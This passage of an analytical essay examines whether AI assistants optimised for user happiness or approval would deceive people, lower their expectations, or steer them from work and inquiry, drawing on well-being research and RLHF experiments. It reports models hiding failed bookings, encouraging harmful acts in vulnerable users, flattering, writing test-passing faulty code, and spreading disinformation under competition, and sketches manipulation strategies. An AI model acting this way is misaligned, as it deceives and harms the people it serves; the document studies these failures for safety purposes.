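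Suppose a woman's days are worth 6 each, she expects this to continue, and γ is 0.9. Her expected total is 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60, so her happiness is 6 + 0.9 × 60 − 60 = 0. If her assistant convinces her that each day will be worth 7 from now on, her expected total rises to 70. Her happiness is 6 + 0.9 × 70 − 60 = 9 on the day of the lie, but 6 + 0.9 × 70 − 70 = −1 on every later day. A lie that made her expect worse days would lower her happiness on the day she heard it and raise it on later days.

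| What she believes her days will be worth | Day of the lie | Each later day | Total over 5 days | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the truth) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | +9 | −1 | +5 | −20 |
| 5 | −9 | +1 | −5 | +20 |

A system that counts her happiness over five days tells her that her prospects are better than they are, and one that counts thirty days tells her they are worse, though her days are the same in each case. If the system discounted her future happiness at her own rate of 0.9 over an unlimited horizon, neither lie would gain anything, because its later effects would exactly cancel the first one.

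The table assumes she goes on believing the lie, but after a month of days worth 6, she would presumably stop expecting 5, and the gain would disappear. To preserve it, the assistant could keep lowering her expectations or discourage her from keeping track, so it would have another reason to draw her away from inquiry.

Pessimism can also prevent happiness. Daswani and Leike describe a learner that can stay where it is and receive no reward, or lose 1 to reach a place that yields 2 at every step. A learner that expects slightly less than zero from moving stays put and is never happy. One that expects slightly more than zero moves, and has one bad step and then many good ones until its expectations catch up. A clever assistant would therefore persuade the woman to take the rewarding course while expecting very little from it, rather than make her pessimistic about everything.

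The evidence that people's feelings work like this comes mainly from gambling games. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues asked players to choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, and to rate their happiness every few rounds. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained the ratings, but current earnings did not. The finding held up among 18,420 people who played on their phones. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues mostly confirmed it in a 2021 preregistered replication, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

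In this model, happiness also rises with the expected value of the gambles people choose, so low expectations have a drawback. Daswani and Leike give the original weights as 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error. If a gamble pays 6, someone who expected 6 gets 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 from it, while someone who expected 2 gets 0.35 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.9. Lowering expectations still increases happiness as long as prediction error has the larger weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, found that it had the larger weight in every group that played their gambling task. They also found that prediction error had a slightly larger effect on mood in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms, at least among people who weren't patients, so an assistant might gain most by manipulating anxious people.

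The exact formula is less certain. When Daswani and Leike tested their formula on the phone data, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the model by Rutledge and colleagues and 0.59 for a model in which happiness follows reward. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so reward and surprise were almost the same.

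In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on racing cars and learn from experience which car was more likely to win. The participants' happiness depended much more on how surprising a win was, given their estimate of the odds, than on how the prize compared with what they expected. Winning is a surprise of 0.2 for someone who thought they had an 80% chance and 0.7 for someone who thought they had a 30% chance. An assistant would then gain more by lying about people's chances of success than about what success is worth.

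People may also enjoy being right. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that in studies of perception, successful prediction is associated with positive feelings, so somebody whose assistant keeps them mistaken might lose some of that pleasure. All these experiments measure feelings during short games, which is weak evidence about happiness over years. It is therefore plausible but unproven that a maximiser would lower people's expectations.

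### The Experience Machine

Someone who thinks only happiness matters would have no objection in principle to these lies if they made people happier. Nozick's thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) challenges that view. A person floats in a tank while electrodes give them any experiences they like, such as climbing Everest or writing a great novel. They forget they are in the tank, and their life there is far more pleasant than the one they left. If only pleasure and pain matter to how well a life goes, the person should get in. Most people say they wouldn't, and Nozick concludes that they care about other things, such as actually climbing the mountain.

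Stephen Law, a philosopher at Oxford, adds two cases in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation. One concerns Truman, the film character whose seemingly loving wife is an actress who resents him. Law imagines a twin with exactly the same experiences whose wife really does love him, and thinks the twin's life is surely far better. In the other, Law can give $100 to a charity and save several lives, or keep the money and take a pill that makes him believe he gave it. He would give the money, even if the pill would leave him happier.

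Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply the thought experiment to AI. They are interested in wireheading, which means raising a reward by tampering with whatever measures it. A chess program that gets a point for each win might, if it were intelligent enough, alter its sensors so that they always report a win. Everitt and Hutter remark that a reinforcement learner would enter the Experience Machine, while an agent that maximises utility would not. By a utility agent they mean one that evaluates the state of the world directly, instead of the evidence it receives:

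reinforcement learner's value of an action = expected reward reading

utility agent's value of an action = expected utility of the resulting state

In the orchard case, suppose proper care gives a 70% chance of healthy trees, while the assistant that fakes the photographs does so little work that the chance is 10%. A healthy orchard is worth 1, and the photographs make the man feel the same as if the trees were healthy. A pure reinforcement learner would prefer the fakes by 1 to 0.7, while a utility agent who valued the trees would prefer the care by 0.7 to 0.1. Most people's refusal to enter the machine suggests that they are closer to utility agents. A system that maximised their reward would then give them a life they would turn down if somebody described it to them.

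Making the AI system a utility agent doesn't by itself protect the man from deception. If the utility it maximises is the strength of his reward signals, it will leave its own sensors alone and tamper with his, because his being happily deceived is a real state of the world and the one the system values. To protect him, the system has to value the orchard itself.

Everitt and Hutter propose a system that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. It may not take an action if it would then expect rewards different from those its beliefs about utility predict. They compare the forbidden actions to looking for milk in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. A similar rule might forbid an assistant from doing anything that stops a man's reactions from being evidence about his orchard. However, their proof covers only a single action and only tampering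 with the system's own reward, and they leave open how to give a system suitable beliefs.

### Hedonist replies

A hedonist can reply that people refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a survey published in 2010. Participants imagined learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, and chose whether to leave. When their real life was in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. In versions without the prison, people split roughly evenly.

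Dan Weijers, another philosopher, reported similar results in 2014 from surveys of about 80 students each. Only 16% chose the machine in Nozick's original scenario. About 30% to 55% chose it in scenarios where people had already spent time both in the machine and outside it, and had enjoyed the machine more. In some of these scenarios, students judged what would be best for somebody else.

The surveys show that much of the resistance in Nozick's version comes from something other than valuing reality, but not that people place no value on it. Around half of De Brigard's participants would have left the only life they knew for one whose only advantage was being real, even though a bias towards the status quo should have kept them in. A participant might also suspect that the real world must be terrible if a pleasure machine provides a life with ordinary troubles. And someone can value reality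 and still prefer the machine to a real life in prison.

Hedonists can also doubt that these choices are good evidence. One reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* predicted that if such machines were easy to get, the streets would be deserted, whatever people now say. That may be so, but people also give in to drugs they wish they had never tried. If people's saying they would refuse the machine is weak evidence that it is bad for them, their using it would also be weak evidence that it is good for them.

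A more powerful reply is that truth matters only for its effects. False beliefs usually cause trouble eventually. The man with the dead orchard might promise apples to his neighbours or turn down a good offer for the land. People who learn to avoid illusions for such reasons can't easily switch off the aversion when a philosopher stipulates that a particular illusion will never cause trouble. That aversion would explain the strong reactions to Truman's marriage, even if his wife's real feelings make no difference to how well his life goes as long as he never finds out.

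Cases with equal pleasure are also weaker evidence than they seem. Someone who is almost certain that only pleasure matters would still choose the twin's life over Truman's, because the real marriage might matter and choosing it sacrifices no pleasure. A better test is how much pleasure people would give up for a real life. The surveys hardly measure this, but people who would leave the machine without knowing what awaits them are accepting at least a risk of a less pleasant life.

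### What each side must accept

A hedonist has to accept that the man who dies happy with his faked photographs lost nothing by being deceived, and that an assistant that told him about the frost would have served him worse. On the same view, if an AI system forges an archive and a historian spends thirty happy years making discoveries in it, her life goes as well as it would have if the documents had been real.

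A hedonist can still object to deception because it may be discovered or harm other people. But the risk of discovery falls as the system gets better at lying, and in some cases nobody else is affected, so the hedonist's case against deceiving the person gets weaker as the system gets more capable.

People who reject hedonism have to accept that someone can suffer a loss without feeling it, and they have to say how much that loss matters. If the old man has a month to live and the news would make that month wretched, most of them would hesitate to tell him, so they must think that enough comfort can outweigh the truth. There is no generally accepted figure for how much is enough, but an AI system that trades comfort off against truth needs one.

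For a desire theorist, whether the fakes harm the man depends more on what he wants. They harm him if he wants to know about his trees, but may not if he asked the assistant in advance to send him pictures of blossom whatever happened. Law similarly accepts chatbots that imitate dead relatives and robots that keep old people company, provided the users know what they are dealing with. An objective-list theorist could respect the man's request and still think he was missing something. A pure reward maximiser would have no reason to wait for the request, because the blossom would please him just as much without it.

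## Whether inquiry and work are rewarding

Even a system that never deceived anyone would draw people away from inquiry and work if other activities scored higher. If a translator spends eight hours a day working and two watching television, whether her AI assistant has a reason to reverse those figures depends on how she feels during each activity and how her feelings affect its score. Several large studies have asked people how they feel during particular activities. Because feelings differ from the reward signals in people's brains, these studies are better evidence about a system scored on reported mood than about one that maximises innate reward.

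### How people feel at work

In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, Kahneman and colleagues (2004) used the day reconstruction method to study how people experience an ordinary day. They asked 909 women who had worked the previous day to divide it into episodes and rate their feelings during each one from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Positive feelings averaged 3.62 at work, 4.19 while watching television and 4.59 while socialising. Of sixteen activities, only commuting scored lower than work. Negative feelings were also strongest at work, though still mild at 0.97. But the women felt more competent at work (4.45) than watching television (3.95), so an assistant scored on that feeling would have had a reason to encourage work over television.

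People answer differently when asked about their job in general. In earlier surveys that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people ranked working at their job just behind being with friends. The researchers think that people answer a general question from their beliefs about what they enjoy, and a question about yesterday from what they felt. The translator could honestly tell her assistant that she loves her job and then rate most hours of it below an evening of television. An assistant that relied on her hourly ratings would look for ways to shorten her career, while one that relied on her general answer would leave it alone.

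Ratings that people gave on their phones during each activity agree with the diaries. In *Are You Happy While You Work?*, Bryson and MacKerron (2013) used an app that prompted people in Britain at random moments to rate their happiness from 0 to 100 and report what they were doing. They analysed 1.3 million replies from 20,946 people with paid jobs, comparing each person's ratings with their own ratings at other times. Happiness was 5.4 points lower when people were working than when they weren't. Of forty activities, only being ill in bed was worse. Happiness was 2.6 points higher when people were watching television and 2.4 points higher when they were playing computer games.

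A mood-maximising assistant wouldn't have to end the translator's career to recover those points, because how people feel at work depends heavily on the circumstances. In the phone data, people at their workplace were 6.5 points less happy than people at home who weren't working, but people who worked at home were only 2.9 points less happy. Those who chatted while they worked were about as happy as people who weren't working. In the diary study, women who felt pressed for time at work rated their enjoyment of it at 2.88, compared with 3.96 for the others. So the assistant could take over the translator's invoices, renegotiate her deadlines and find her some company. But chatting without working was associated with a rise of about 6 points, so the assistant would still have some incentive to shorten her working day, though a smaller one.

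Passive leisure doesn't always score highest for mood, either. Lovemaking ranked first in the phone data, followed by theatres and concerts (9.3), museums, exhibitions and libraries (8.8) and sport (8.1). Singing or performing (7.0) and hobbies and crafts (5.5) also scored well above television, although reading (1.5) did not. An assistant that planned by these averages would move the translator from office work to something like a choir. But the museum average, for example, comes from visits that people chose to make, often with company and on a free afternoon, and a fifth visit in the same week might score much lower than the first.

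### Pleasant or worthwhile

A score can also depend on whether an activity was worth doing. In *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities*, White and Dolan (2009) had 625 people rate both their feelings during each episode of the previous day and their thoughts about it, such as how much they agreed that it was worthwhile or meaningful. Jarrett (2009) reports in *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all* that work scored poorly on pleasure but highest of eighteen activities on the ratings of thoughts, with time with children close behind.

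White and Dolan call this second rating "reward", but it is people's judgement of an activity, and it may have little to do with the reward signal that drives their learning. It reflects more than a sense of duty, since commuting scored low on both ratings. People have to commute as well as work, but they seem to find work more worthwhile.

### Days without work

Hourly ratings can't show what a life without work would be like. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in and around Berlin and Magdeburg. The employed rated their lives as a whole at 7.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the unemployed rated theirs at 4.6. But the two groups' days were almost the same in how pleasant they were, averaging 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed. Knabe and colleagues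 calculated these scores by subtracting the average negative feeling during each activity from the average positive one, then weighting the results by time.

Two effects cancelled out. The unemployed enjoyed almost everything less. They rated television 4.39 and meals 5.00, while the employed rated them 5.27 and 6.17. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect and estimate that it lowered the unemployed's score for the day by 0.45 points. But the unemployed spent no time at work, which the employed rated only 2.72, and spent almost twice as long socialising. This different use of time raised their score by 0.46 points.

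A capable assistant might be able to separate these effects. If the translator could stop working but keep her income and her standing among her friends, she might avoid the saddening effect and still have the free time. She would then score roughly 0.46 points higher than if she kept working, on a scale from −10 to 10. That gain is small, but even a small gain can determine what a maximiser chooses.

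The estimate assumes that her free time would be just as pleasant without any work to rest from. In the German study, employed people's ratings rose from 4.00 on weekdays to 5.58 on Sundays, while unemployed people's rose only from 4.14 to 4.68. Some of the pleasure of a Sunday may come from the week of work before it. This is plausible because rats value food more when they have worked hard for it than when the same food came easily, as Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) report in *The Effort Paradox*. If people are similar, work produces some of the pleasure they report during leisure, and an assistant that removed the work because of its low rating would also make the leisure less pleasant. But poverty and shame could also explain why the unemployed enjoy their Sundays less. Knabe and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so their data can't separate these explanations.

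Results from other countries differ. Hoang and Knabe analysed diaries from the UK Time-Use Survey and found that employed people enjoyed their days less on average than unemployed people. In the United States, Krueger (2012) found in *Time Use, Emotional Well-Being and Unemployment* that the unemployed were sadder on an average day despite their extra leisure, and that their sadness fell significantly when they found work. The American finding covers only sadness, but the drop is better evidence that employment itself matters because it comes from following the same people over time.

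The advantage of having a job is much clearer in life satisfaction. Even among Germans with similar incomes, ages and health, the unemployed scored about 1.2 points lower. Knabe and colleagues suggest that people get used to the daily routine of unemployment but still see a job as part of a proper life. An assistant scored on its users' life satisfaction would therefore have a reason either to help an unemployed user find work or to persuade him to stop wanting it.

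### Whether thinking is unpleasant

Inquiry takes mental effort, which people tend to find unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, ranging from flight simulators to laboratory puzzles. Participants all filled in the same questionnaire about how much effort a task took and how insecure, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt. On 100-point scales, the average unpleasant feeling rose by 0.85 points for each extra point of average effort (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96).

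The link held for tasks with and without feedback, and for people with and without a university education. It was weaker in studies from Asia, and David and colleagues speculate that this may have to do with the long hours many schoolchildren there spend studying.

This is weaker evidence about inquiry than it looks. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) object in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that the questionnaire measures how difficult a task was rather than how intensely people thought. Somebody struggling with a badly designed form would report a lot of effort without thinking deeply about anything. They also say it is unclear whether the studies included any thinking that people had chosen to do of their own accord. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that, in such thinking, more effort goes with less unpleasant feeling. David and colleagues had considered something like this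 second point, and reported that control over the task, feedback and other features that should encourage intrinsic motivation made no difference. But even when people had some control over a laboratory task, somebody else had set it.

The German diaries weakly suggest that choice matters. Employed people who took a course that day rated it 6.4, well above television, while unemployed people rated theirs 3.2, well below it. The employed may have chosen their courses, while the unemployed were under pressure to find a job. These figures come from 3% of the employed and 5% of the unemployed, fewer than twenty people in each group, so they could easily be due to chance.

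David and colleagues ask why millions of people play chess if mental effort is unpleasant. They answer that players put up with the effort because they enjoy winning and getting better. If so, people can choose an activity that feels unpleasant while they are doing it. A system scored on the player's mood during a long endgame would then offer something easier, while one scored on what the player chooses to do would offer another game.

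Inzlicht and colleagues argue that effort can attract people as well as put them off, which they call the effort paradox. Mountaineers value a climb because it is hard, and people will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture ready-made. Much of this extra value lies in the result and arises only after the person has done the work, so they would miss out on it if an assistant delivered the finished bookcase.

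People can also learn to like effort itself. Inzlicht and colleagues describe experiments in which students and children rewarded for demanding mental tasks later persisted longer at unrelated ones than those rewarded for easy tasks. A taste acquired this way falls outside Butlin's definition of reward, but it would still matter to a system that plans ahead. Rewarding a child for hard problems now could make years of later problems less unpleasant.

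### Curiosity and unwelcome facts

Curiosity may compensate for the effort of inquiry. The hopeful view assumes that learning progress, the rate at which a person's predictions improve, is rewarding in itself. *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people seek it. Participants chose freely among learning games of varying difficulty, including a random one that nobody could learn. They used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy, but the models that best predicted their choices also included learning progress. This supports the idea that people seek learning progress when choosing between things to learn, but it doesn't show that they would choose any of the games over a film.

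In the racing-car experiment by Blain and Rutledge, people's happiness changed with what they learned about the odds. This does not show that learning is pleasant, because people learn as much from an unexpected loss as from an unexpected win, but the loss makes them feel worse.

Sometimes people would rather not know. *The Ostrich Effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) found that investors looked up the value of their portfolios less often when the market was flat or falling than when it was rising. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. A genetic test can tell them whether they will develop it, but few take it before they have symptoms, and those who don't tend to plan their lives as if they were healthy. If learning progress were people's only reward, nearly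 all of them would take the test, because little else they could do would remove so much uncertainty.

An assistant scored on the investor's mood this week has a reason to help her avoid looking at her losses. If the score covers her whole retirement, the assistant might score higher by showing her the losses while she can still save more. The Huntington's case is harder, because no treatment can stop the disease, and knowing about it mainly helps people plan. Even over decades, an accurate forecast may bring someone less pleasure than false hope, so scoring over a long period doesn't guarantee that the assistant will encourage them to find out.

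### An evening of study

The length of the horizon often decides whether learning pays. Suppose that an evening of study scores 3 and adds 1 to each of the next thirty evenings, because the person gets more out of what they read and has more to talk about. An evening of entertainment scores 6 and adds nothing. If the system counts tonight and k later evenings, where k is at most thirty, the totals are

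study = 3 + k

entertainment = 6

Study scores lower if the system looks one or two evenings ahead, ties at three, and scores higher beyond that. Over the whole month, it scores higher by 33 to 6. If the system discounts later evenings instead of ignoring those past a cutoff, study scores higher when the discount factor γ is above about 0.75.

The result depends just as much on the size of the later benefit. If study added a tenth of a point to each later evening instead of a whole point, it would only catch up with entertainment at the end of the month. The benefit seems to be small when the score is mood. Kahneman and colleagues found that income and education had little effect on how much people enjoyed an ordinary day. In the German study, university graduates had no better days than people without vocational training who had similar incomes and the same employment status, though they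 were about 0.7 points more satisfied with their lives. People with vocational training did have better days, by about 0.6 points. None of these comparisons proves that education caused the difference, and comparing people with similar incomes leaves out whatever study adds by raising their pay. But they suggest that a mood-maximising system might choose entertainment even with a very long horizon, while a system that maximised life satisfaction would choose study.

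People often choose entertainment on nights when they wish they were studying, and a reward-maximising system can help them study instead. In *Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2019) used AI to assign points to each step of a long task so that the step with the most points would also be the best one in the long run. In the example above, the method would show 33 points for studying tonight and 6 for entertainment, so somebody who thought only about tonight's points would study. In four increasingly realistic experiments, they found that this approach could help people make better decisions faster, procrastinate less and finish their work on time.

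The experiments are good evidence that optimising a reward can support effort, at least over the length of an experiment. But the points only help people pursue a goal that somebody has already chosen, and the same calculation would work equally well if that goal were to finish every series on a streaming service.

### Which scores favour inquiry and work

A system scored on mood at each moment is the most likely to draw the translator away from her job and from hard thinking, though it may lead her to visit a museum rather than lie on the sofa. The scores on which work does well are mostly based on her judgements about herself and her life. Work did well on these judgements in studies where no one was trying to change them.

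| What the score counts | What it favours | How a system could raise it without inquiry or work |
|---|---|---|
| Mood at each moment | Leisure over most paid work, and probably easy tasks over hard ones | Supply pleasant leisure |
| Feeling competent | Work over television | Praise the person for trivial things |
| How worthwhile an activity seems | Work over the other activities studied | Persuade the person that a pastime is important |
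| Life satisfaction | Having a job and, less certainly, education | Lower the person's ambitions |
| Learning progress | Challenges that the person can master | Supply an endless series of new games |

The assistant can raise the translator's mood without lying to her, because many kinds of leisure really are more pleasant than work. If the designer rewards one of the judgements instead of mood, the translator's job is safer as long as the assistant can't easily change her mind. But the assistant then has more to gain from flattering and misleading her.

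## What AI systems trained on human feedback have learned to do

An assistant that would gain a lot from flattering the translator may still never learn to do it, because training can reward a lie only after the system has tried one. Training usually starts from a model that already behaves fairly well, so someone could accept the theorem about influence and still expect trained systems to be honest in practice. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by training language models on approval and watching what they learn. OpenAI has run a roughly similar experiment, less deliberately, on its own customers.

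### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports the most direct test. Williams and colleagues (among them Micah Carroll, who had worked on the theorem) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win its users' approval. The model had already been through safety training, and almost all its behaviour was unproblematic at the start.

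In each round of training, the model talked to many simulated users, played by a second language model that also rated the replies. Conversations with especially good or bad ratings counted as a thumbs up or thumbs down. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. Nobody told the model to look for clever ways of pleasing people, and it could discover new behaviour only through the randomness in its choice of words.

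Williams and colleagues picked four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble, and wrote the simulated users accordingly.

| Setting | What the simulated users approve of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that they badly want to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Help with a booking | A booking that seems to be going well | To hide the fact that the booking had failed |
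| Advice on a risky choice | The conversation as a whole, if they made the harmful choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them made that choice |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking questions as though nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. This matches the hidden error messages in the theory by Lang and colleagues, except that here the model reports its results in words.

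Feedback training can teach a model to lie even if the model first does so only by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that before this training a model falsely claims success in one failed booking out of 200. In 3,200 failed bookings it will tell about 16 such lies, and nearly all of them will earn a thumbs up. If each round of training triples the rate, it will rise from 0.5% to about 40% in four rounds. The model will tell the lie occasionally at the start because "your flight is booked" is an ordinary sentence that it has seen countless times.

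### Two users in a hundred

One objection is that most people aren't like these simulated users. In a conversation about addiction, many would rather hear a difficult truth than get encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups, only one of which gave gameable feedback, meaning approval that a system can win by harmful or dishonest means. The model saw a short description of each user, which hinted that the person was either gullible and over-dependent on the chatbot or independent in making decisions.

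Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned to identify them. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else proper advice. The users' descriptions didn't have to mention gullibility, because the model could tell the groups apart just as well by other differences.

One might expect the other 98% to drown out the vulnerable few, and they would if the model had to treat everyone alike. Suppose that harmful encouragement scores +1 with a vulnerable user and −1 with anybody else, and that good advice scores the reverse. Then the average scores are:

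encouraging everyone = 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96

advising everyone well = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

encouraging only the vulnerable = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.00

Treating the two groups differently gains only 0.04, but it costs nothing with the majority, so their honest feedback does nothing to discourage it.

Training on users' feedback is more dangerous than training on paid raters' feedback. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. It may have a lot of information about a user, especially if it has access to earlier conversations, so it can learn tricks that work on that particular person. A good tutor uses the same kind of information to tailor explanations to a pupil, and a designer can't easily allow that use while preventing the other.

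### Safety data, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety-training examples into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly declined.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harmfulness, and they also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

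In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter missed this because a remark about the weather looks harmless. Someone who decides to stay at home may never learn that the tool failed, though most travellers would eventually discover a false confirmation.

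This result comes closest to the fear that a reward maximiser will draw people away from what they were trying to do. The assistant can't make the booking, so it weakens the user's wish to travel, much as the violinist's assistant scored higher by making her care less about playing well. The assistant did this within two turns of conversation, having learned it in training after the filter blocked the easier strategy.

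The filter had a different weakness in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests gave little warning of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained and original models' scores did not differ. At that rate, a tester who sampled fifty users at random would have about a 36% chance of meeting no gameable ones, and the public tests weren't written with such users in mind. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy conversations safer.

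Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. The model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, misreading the user's situation if necessary. Sometimes it openly endorsed manipulating users for the users' own benefit. If this written reasoning reflects how the model reached its replies, a system can come to deceive people without ever stating that it seeks their approval, and asking it to explain itself won't expose the problem. But Williams and colleagues point out that such reasoning is an unreliable guide to what goes on inside a model.

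### Simulated users and real evaluators

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some were not very realistic. In the advice setting, simulated users had a good time after trying something harmful such as theft, which isn't what usually happens to real people. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real people need to behave like the simulated ones for the model to find them during training. That reply is reasonable for the therapy setting, where they tested it. It is hardly needed for the booking setting, because real users would also miss an error that only the assistant can see.

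The same harmful behaviour also emerged when the researchers trained Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Llama-3-8B has.

A more serious limit is that each conversation lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten, the training became unstable and the models did no more harm than before. The theory predicts that gradually changing people's values earns more reward over long horizons. These experiments suggest that this particular method couldn't train models to do that in 2024, but they don't show whether training in general would.

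*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), published at about the same time, reports an experiment with real people. Wen and colleagues gave models ordinary training on human approval, then checked people's judgements of the models' answers against the correct answers. The training led the models to mislead people about factual and programming questions. On programming tasks, they learned to write partly wrong code that passed every test the evaluators had designed. The code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

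Some earlier work had used scoring rules that were deliberately easy to exploit. Wen and colleagues studied what standard practice would produce, and found that methods for catching deliberately trained deception may not catch the unintended kind. An evaluator who approves a faulty program gains nothing from believing that it works, so in this experiment training taught the model to exploit people's mistakes rather than to give them what they enjoy. It became clear the next year whether users would reward something they did enjoy, such as flattery.

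### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including scores for an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

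It doesn't take much to tip such a balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If w is the share of the total that comes from users' ratings,

honest reply = 8 − 4w

flattering reply = 6 + 3w

so honesty scores higher until w reaches two sevenths, or about 29%, and flattery scores higher after that. A change from 25% to 30% would look minor to the engineers and reverse what the model learned to do.

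The checks before release resembled those that failed in the laboratory. The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The same kind of evidence had helped to make the model sycophantic.

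OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions in response to the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The update was a much weaker form of reward maximisation than the experiments used, because users' ratings were only one signal among several. It was also much less controlled, because it changed the model's memory and data as well. Nobody can say exactly how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

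Sycophancy can be reduced. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* (2025) reports that both companies' models were sycophantic to some degree. In August OpenAI said that its newer model, GPT-5, was substantially less sycophantic. If training on approval inevitably led to flattery, OpenAI should have found this much harder, because it was still collecting users' approval.

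### Judging in hindsight

In its first explanation of the affair, which users reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That suggests an obvious remedy, asking people for their judgment later.

*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, had tested a version of it a few months earlier. Waiting to see how each piece of advice works out would be slow, so the method simulates what happens next and shows this to the evaluator, who uses it to judge the advice. In the booking example, the evaluator would read about the traveller arriving at the airport without a ticket. If the simulated future always exposes the lie, the AI is no longer rewarded for lying.

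In simulations of three kinds of consultancy and in experiments with people, models trained this way gave significantly more useful advice than models trained on immediate feedback, and their users remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks. More useful advice is only indirect evidence that the models deceived people less, since an adviser can also become more useful by recommending better things. But the result suggests that a system does not have to choose between pleasing people and serving them.

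The remedy is limited by how accurately it simulates the future. *RLHS* concedes that a simple simulation will miss some long chains of causes, and the loss of a skill is likely to involve one. If an assistant writes a student's essay, a simulation that stops when the marks come out will show a delighted student and miss the harm two years later, when she has to write something herself. Hindsight also doesn't protect someone whose judgement the assistant has altered in the meantime, so the traveller who decided that New York wasn't worth the trouble would look back and approve.

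### Competing for an audience

Many systems have to please people other than their users. The restaurant owner's assistant, for example, did well for her by deceiving the diners. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition teaches language models to deceive people in this way. They trained models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media posters, then measured how else the models had changed.

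| Competition | Gain for the competitor | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These things happened even when the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. Training also influences what a model writes, and it favours posts that attract more readers over truthful ones that attract fewer, regardless of the instruction.

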